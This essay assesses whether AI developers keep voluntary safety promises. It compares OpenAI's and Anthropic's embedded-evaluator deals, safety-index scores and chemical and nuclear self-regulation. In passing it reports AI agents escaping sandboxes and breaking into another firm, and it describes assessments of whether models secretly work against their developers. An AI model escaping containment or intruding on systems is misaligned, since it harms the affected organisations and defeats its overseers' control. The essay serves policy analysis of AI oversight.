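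OpenAI certainly had other reasons. A company whose agents have broken into another firm faces lawsuits, worried customers and official inquiries, and each further incident makes these problems worse. The break-ins therefore raised the expected penalty for carrying on, which bears on the earlier condition for keeping a promise. They also exposed a danger to OpenAI itself, since agents that can escape a sandbox can damage their developer's own systems. All five decisions concerned risks that threaten the developer as well as outsiders.

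Karnofsky's forecast has therefore held up, though perhaps less comfortably than he expected. Only the restrictions on Astra look like the direct result of a safety policy, and they don't seem to have delayed the model much. But a reader of the forecast in February would probably not have predicted that OpenAI would stop frontier training over an incident it had already contained. That decision fits both readings, either as a lesson from July (growing pains) or as damage control (the structural reading). A better test would be whether a company with no recent scandal accepts a long delay over a danger that falls mainly on outsiders, such as help with biological weapons. Neither company made such a decision in these months.

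### Altman's pledge

A promise to let outsiders in is easier to check than a promise to pause, because the outsiders can report what access they get. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would match this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as saying the evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems.

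Such a promise is a smaller sacrifice than a pause, but it carries risks that a company can't easily control. Evaluators may find something embarrassing, or reveal a trade secret when they explain how they reached their conclusions. Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, another Reuters report.

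Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published four areas for safety assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It wanted time to fix any problems the assessors found before they published their findings. Security researchers often accept such a delay because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The argument for waiting is weaker for findings about a company's conduct.

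### Three dismissals during the negotiations

In early October, while still negotiating with the assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Scripps News reported that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

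OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said that, beyond the broken rules on sensitive information, its investigation had found a breach of trust that went further than their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

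Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something that he thought the investigators needed and that OpenAI thought they should not have. Any company that brings in evaluators has to decide what they may be told, and an inexperienced one could easily leave the rules vague. But OpenAI can't use that excuse, because it insists its rules were clear.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. OpenAI could keep the details private and still let someone independent read the findings and say publicly whether they support its account.

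The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise about outside evaluators, which they feared it was abandoning. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts, and announced them less than six weeks later. The researchers were wrong if they expected no evaluators at all, but their fear looks more reasonable when one compares the contracts with what Altman had said.

### What OpenAI gave the assessors

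OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with agreed questions, models and periods |
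| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of them has the access of an ordinary employee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

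In October, METR published a proposal for assessing whether a developer's models do what they should. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Within the chosen training run, however, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

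Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they have overlooked. Apollo can speak only to people OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

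That last rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. Someone worried about a decision by their own managers would have to notify the company before explaining the problem, only weeks after the October dismissals.

### What the assessors can publish

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI restrict what Apollo publishes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its two reports, which can include a good deal of the evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way.

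Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system. If Apollo can find the warning in the records, it can report it. If the only evidence is the conversation, OpenAI has to confirm the story first. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material just because it might make the company look bad. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps this agreement, since they won't see what it withheld.

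Transluce has accepted a more serious restriction. It will examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can't publish any results about such models. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed escapes by unreleased models, so the public won't see results about the kind of model that has caused much of the recent trouble. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but the public will have to trust the committee to do so.

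The right to describe these limits matters because a company has some reason to refuse less often if it knows its refusals will become public. Transluce plans to list publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions an essential part of the deal.

Financial ties also affect independence. OpenAI does not pay Transluce and covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but neither makes it an independent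 check on the company.

### Progress since August, and the missing standard

How good these agreements look depends on the comparison, but they are a great improvement on the summer's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out that investigation. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, and they ended up with six, or 18 working days between the three of them. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's team of six will have about 500 working days if all of them work full time for four months.

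This partly fulfills Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally.

OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard for this, but Altman did not need one to make his promise, since he defined the access by comparing it with an employee's. OpenAI also had earlier work to draw on. By November, METR had published its proposals and Anthropic had an arrangement in place. The AI Evaluator Forum had also issued AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, which Transluce will use to document its time at OpenAI. The lack of an agreed standard could explain why OpenAI was unsure about details such as redaction,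 but not why none of the assessors can read Slack.

Korbak, who had seen such an investigation from the inside, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy, and the November agreements may fully comply with it.

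People disagree about whether OpenAI acted freely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced the company to act, and notes that California sued it in the same week. But the statement it relies on is only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord, which has no penalties. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for bringing in credible assessors without being forced to. Pressure probably explains why OpenAI acted in autumn 2026 rather than a year earlier, but the company was still free to choose the terms.

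Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can still deliver what he promised. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access. If that happens, the November agreements will look like a cautious first attempt.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic made the same promise and has come much closer to keeping it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

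Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove only narrowly defined categories of information, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo is limited to people the company has approved.

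Comparing METR's position at Anthropic with the weakest arrangement at OpenAI would be unfair, because only METR has so far received the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is still at an early stage. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

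The METR agreement still poses a problem for a strict version of the structural argument. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers and have similar secrets to protect, yet one accepted much more scrutiny than the other. Incentives may still explain part of the difference, because a company that markets itself as cautious has more to gain from being seen to keep this promise. Publicity may also have helped. CNA reports that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations, and the news that both companies wanted control over publication came out only days before the announcement.

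METR published a report on 5 November about how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. NPR says the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some worried people called for new regulation. Anthropic had accepted the risk of reports like this when it gave up its veto.

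## Whether performance is improving with experience

METR's team has worked inside Anthropic only since October, and OpenAI's assessors have barely started, so neither arrangement can show a trend yet. Finding one requires scoring the same companies several times. If inexperience causes the shortfalls, each company's scores should rise over the years on both cheap and expensive duties. If incentives cause them, companies' documents should improve while their scores on expensive duties stay flat or fall.

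Three sets of scores are detailed enough to compare with these predictions. They cover safety frameworks, safety practices in general, and openness. All three rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves.

### Good practices that few companies copy

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers thought these low scores might be natural in such a young field.

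One round of scores can't show whether any company is improving. But the researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic. At least one company has already written down each of these commitments, so a company that lacks them can't claim that nobody knows how to make them.

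| Area | What it covers | Best scores combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who advises and who audits | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | Setting limits on risk and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

The combined scores look like those of a young practice. The best scores add up to 75% for governance, which a company can borrow from older industries, but only 39% for measuring the risk of an AI model, which may require methods that researchers are still developing. But the median company does about as badly at both. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

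Managers have a reason to leave auditors and risk officers out of the policy, because one with real authority can hold up a launch. Missing science doesn't explain the omission, and neither does money, since an auditor's salary is tiny next to the cost of a delayed model. This modestly supports the structural reading. The support would be stronger if most of the frameworks had been older, or if the study had covered conduct as well as text. A framework's text is an incomplete guide to conduct, since a large listed company such as Microsoft has internal auditors whether or not its framework gives them a role.

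### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the fourth edition of a report card that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, began in December 2024. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and the institute converted these to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F) and averaged them. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

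The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner. When it published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its president, Max Tegmark, said that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that only legally binding standards would work. The institute hopes the grades will put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

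A harsh examiner can still detect a trend if the harshness stays the same, so the institute's stance casts more doubt on the C+ than on changes between editions. The rubric is a bigger problem. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had 42 indicators, the second edition had 33, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had 35. Six companies appear in all four editions:

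| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
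| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

The bottom row shows why it matters to compare the same companies over time. In July 2026 the average for all companies fell by 0.28, but a good part of that fall came from adding the French company Mistral, which scored 0.33. (Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.) The average for the six long-standing companies fell by only 0.11, after rising by almost 40% in the first year.

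Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points between the last two editions, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's summary table, although the text of the same report still gives it a C+. DeepSeek, which joined in the second edition, went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 within a year, though its practices probably didn't change that much.

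The separate domains are more informative than the totals. Here are the three leading companies' grades in the first and latest editions, with the average change in points:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | D+ to B+ | D- to B- | D to B- | +1.9 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to B- | D- to C+ | D- to C | +1.4 |
| Governance and accountability | C+ to B | D+ to C | D+ to C- | +0.6 |
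| Risk assessment | C+ to C+ | C to C+ | C to C+ | +0.2 |
| Existential safety | D+ to D+ | D- to D+ | D to D | +0.2 |
| Current harms | B- to B- | D+ to C | C+ to C | +0.1 |

The two domains that improved most are the ones that depend most on what companies write and publish. Risk assessment, where the institute asks reviewers to look at the tests companies have actually run, hardly changed. This is close to what the structural reading predicts.

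Under this kind of grading, a company can drop its most demanding promise and still get a better mark. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, the period in which the company dropped its pause commitment. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers choose their own weights, and Anthropic's new policy was the most detailed in the industry.

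The growing-pains reading offers a good explanation for two of the three domains that stayed flat. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, which nobody yet knows how to do. The current harms domain gained two indicators in July 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and both gave reviewers new grounds for criticism.

The decline in risk assessment is harder to explain away. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, which make the fairest comparison because the institute kept all 35 indicators. Companies could have their safety tests independently reviewed without any scientific breakthrough, but the panel complained that almost none did. It also complained that companies defined danger too narrowly.

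The panel also found that no company had run a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, on the flagship model under review. A year earlier, Anthropic had been the only company to run one for biological risks. Companies may no longer want to pay for these trials. But Anthropic has complained that new models come out before the trials finish, which would also explain the lapse, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

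The contrast between rules and conduct is clearer in whistleblowing. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic promised that year to publish its own, and had done so by July 2026. But reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated critics worse than their policies implied. Meta, for instance, had enforced an agreement that forbade someone to criticise the company.

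Meta is also the only one of the six whose score rose in every edition. It started from almost nothing, and by July 2026 it was running more tests and had described its risks in more detail. Meta started late, and its catching up is good evidence of learning, even though it too weakened its promise to pause.

All this evidence runs only to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the summer's break-ins, the pauses that followed or METR's access to Anthropic. Grades in the next edition could rise or fall sharply.

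### Openness rose and then fell

A longer series, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures only how much companies disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run.) Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the index in October 2023. It awards up to 100 points for disclosing information such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use a model.

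| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The researchers kept the same indicators for the second edition but changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, while in 2024 they asked each company for a report. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators as a result. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from companies sharing, when asked, what they already knew. Some of the zeros in the White House scorecard by Wang and colleagues may likewise be there only because nobody asked the companies for the information.

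*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, rewrote the indicators and added new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Several important companies did not submit reports, so the researchers collected the information on six of them, including Anthropic and Mistral. Each of these changes could lower the average score, and companies that prepare their own reports do score considerably higher.

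The newcomers can't fully explain the decline, because the established companies lost points too. Amazon fell by 2, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Harder questions could still explain some of these losses. The best evidence that companies really became less open is cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Even so, its total score had risen from 25 in 2023 to 66.

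Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They have commercial reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of training data can help a rival or an author who wants to sue, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Wan and colleagues also found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. That fits the structural reading, in which a company cares about its reputation only up to a point.

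But openness is a poor measure of whether companies keep their safety promises. IBM scored 95, the highest in the transparency index's history, yet it was one of the eight companies that had still not published the safety framework they promised in Seoul. Meta's transparency score halved between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while its grade in the AI Safety Index went up. Many of the transparency points are for disclosing facts with little bearing on safety, such as how much water a company used in training or how it organises its staff.

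### Whether early signatories did better because they were early

Some companies signed the White House commitments before others, which allows another comparison. The six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' data (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all signed in the first round, in July 2023, and each scored at least 60%. The published figures imply that these six averaged at least 72%, while the other ten averaged roughly 40%.

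The leaders had only two more months of experience than eight of the other ten companies, which signed in September 2023. That can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 30 points. Inflection signed on the same day as the leaders and scored lower than all six. Only Apple signed much later, and its 13% may partly reflect having had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

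Size doesn't explain the gap either. Apple came last although it is one of the largest companies in the world, and Nvidia and IBM also finished below Anthropic, which had far fewer employees than IBM.

The kind of business each company runs is a better explanation. The six leaders all build powerful general-purpose models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Several of the promises, including the one on model weights, suit such companies better than they suit the rest.

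The leaders may also have been ahead before they signed. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, several months before the first signing. A company could therefore get credit for a practice unrelated to the commitments. Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the promises changed what companies did.

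### When the yardstick moves

Some faults in these series would be easy to fix. Four of the AI Safety Index's reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have sat on all four panels. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish these four reviewers' average grades on the indicators that have stayed the same. Readers would then know that any change in those averages was not due to new indicators or new reviewers.

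But better record-keeping won't reveal what companies keep secret. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. Strong security is among the most expensive things a safety framework can require, so the two readings differ most in their predictions about a duty that the Institute can't grade in its index.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies against absolute standards, but what counts as adequate depends on what a model can do, and models keep getting more powerful. By spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and some of its successful runs cost less than $50. Safeguards that would have been more than adequate for a chatbot in 2023 may be far too weak for a model like that. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's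 institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the same problem across the industry. More organisations have adopted policies for responsible AI, but these efforts are not keeping pace with how fast companies deploy AI.

Suppose a company tests its model for 8 of the 10 dangers that matter in one year. The next year it tests for 12, but 20 now matter because its new model is much more capable. The company is testing for 50% more dangers, but its coverage has fallen from 80% to 60%. One examiner could honestly report that the company is improving, and another that it is getting worse.

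OpenAI's treatment of its unreleased models became more dangerous without anyone at the company becoming less careful. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use". That would have worried few people in 2023, when a model could do little harm from inside its developer's offices, but it looked much worse after the Hugging Face break-in.

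The fair way to measure improvement depends on what the company promised. A promise to publish a model card requires about the same thing however powerful the model is, so a company that publishes on time more often has improved. But in a safety framework, the company promises safeguards that match what its models can do. If the safeguards fall behind the models, the company is breaking that promise, even if it works harder every year. For promises of this kind, the growing-pains reading holds only if companies learn faster than their models improve.

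## Whether voluntary codes hold without outside enforcement

AI companies have published safety frameworks for only three years, too short a time to show whether the companies can learn as fast as their models advance. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have run their own codes for decades, and researchers have studied what those codes achieved.

Suppose these older records show that an industry's conduct improved only after outsiders gained the power to check it and punish failures. On the growing-pains reading, this is how a practice matures, with companies trying out a code and governments later enforcing the parts that work, while on the structural reading it proves that the promises alone failed.

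Supporters of either reading can favor outside inspection, so evidence from before inspections begin is more useful for deciding between them. If experience is enough to make companies improve, those that join a voluntary code should improve faster than similar companies that don't. If incentives determine how companies behave, members should not improve faster, at least where improvement is expensive and mostly benefits other people.

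### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

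The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for the results. A member had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

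Much of this resembles an AI company's safety framework. One difference is that American law requires chemical plants to report how much of each toxic chemical they release, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox could therefore compare members with non-members, using 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between that figure and its actual emissions.

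Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a small margin of 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero, but that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results show no sign that the programme helped, though they don't establish that it did harm.

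Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but the association would have been wrong to credit its code. After 1989, the non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rose by less than two. Data on members alone would have made the code look more effective. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more for companies outside it, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to those companies.

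### Whether the members were different from the start

Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison less reliable. If companies that expected to struggle to cut their pollution joined to get advice, the programme would look worse than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger raised this objection in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They also doubted the figures King and Lenox used to estimate changes in output. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

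The researchers therefore looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join, and membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. If emissions there change when such pressure leads Dow to join, the programme is the likely cause. The method fails if cleaner techniques spread easily between a company's plants, but the researchers ran statistical checks for that.

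*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of progress.

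That number depends a good deal on the method. The working paper, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, found increases of only 7–9%, and only in some of its analyses. But neither version of the study found that members had reduced their pollution more than comparable plants. By 2001 the programme was twelve years old, so inexperience was a weak explanation for this.

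King and Lenox offer a plausible explanation for why a promise to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more. They suggest that membership works like insurance. A member can tell courts and campaigners that it follows accepted practice, so it has less reason to spend money on real improvements. Later research suggests that members did gain this kind of protection. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that government inspectors made fewer planned visits to members. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. According to Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry had formed its self-regulatory body.

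Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has similarly complained that Anthropic used its policy to promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. A voluntary code can reduce outside pressure before it reduces the danger, even though that pressure may be what would have reduced it.

### Accidents were a different matter

Responsible Care did better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found fewer accidents at those whose owners belonged to the program.

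The programme had the same members and the same lack of penalties in both cases, so something else must explain the difference, most likely who is harmed. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production. Accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to the slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, and a company saves money by not reducing it.

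This is good evidence for the growing-pains reading, within limits. Companies that already wanted fewer accidents could learn from each other how to prevent them, without an inspector forcing them to. The same may be true of preventing AI agents from escaping a sandbox, but it is less likely to be true of preventing a model from helping a stranger make a biological weapon.

### What auditors added

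The trade association announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. If Responsible Care had failed only because companies assessed themselves, their performance should have improved once the audits began.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested whether third-party audits reduced emissions among members of a voluntary program, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after the audits began with the change at other plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018)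 used the same approach on accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no statistically significant effect.

A study can miss a modest improvement, so these results don't prove that the audits were useless. But the design of the audits gives reason to expect little from them. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in an early draft (2013) that auditors certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting and tracking goals. The company still chose the goals, so it could pass with a modest target as long as its system was well run.

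The same draft also gives the other side some support. It reports that government rules covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002, which may have left the auditors little to improve. Holden Karnofsky hoped that safety frameworks would develop this way, with voluntary measures gradually becoming law. The two percentages don't show whether legislators learned from the code or would have passed the same rules without it.

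### Why peer pressure worked on nuclear operators

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of the problem the operators shared. Another serious accident might turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company's future depended on its most careless competitor.

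The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced people to inspect and grade each plant, then privately tells the chief executives how their plants compare. Most executives don't want their peers to see them at the bottom of the list. The pressure is stronger because the peers have a real grievance: a badly run plant puts their own businesses at risk.

Rees judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who summarise his work, identify three conditions that the chemical industry lacked: INPO had far fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stood behind INPO as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one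 case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Operators also had a financial reason to cooperate. The mutual insurer that covers American nuclear plants considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs an operator money even if the NRC never learns of it.

All this gave utilities more reason to keep their promises. Expert inspectors were likely to discover a broken promise, the NRC and the insurer could penalize it, and the chief executives' meetings put reputations at stake. Keeping a promise also cost less, because a utility that closed a reactor for repairs usually didn't lose its customers to a rival.

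Rees's evidence is weaker in one way than the evidence from the chemical studies, because every operator joined INPO at about the same time and there were no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and some of the improvement must be due to that. If INPO is the best example of industry self-regulation, it still operated alongside a powerful agency.

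### When a promise is more than a gesture

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for the conditions that make promises of self-regulation work in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These two findings are compatible because an inspector can visit often without threatening anyone. Short and Toffel think heavy-handed threats can weaken a company's own wish to behave well, while regular attention supports it. Facilities with a bad record were much less likely to keep their commitments.

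They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. This leaves some room for the growing-pains reading, because promises can add something to the law. It does not support using promises in place of law. It also suggests that the companies with the worst records, whose promises matter most, are the least likely to keep them.

Andrew King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often use outsiders to check compliance, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. AI companies have such a place in the Frontier Model Forum.

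### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A handful of AI companies build the most capable models, while the chemical association had about 180 members. A careless company can hide in a large group, and its share of the blame is small. Frontier developers know who their competitors are and can watch what they do. In this respect they are closer to the nuclear operators, so the chemical studies may make their prospects for self-regulation look too bleak.

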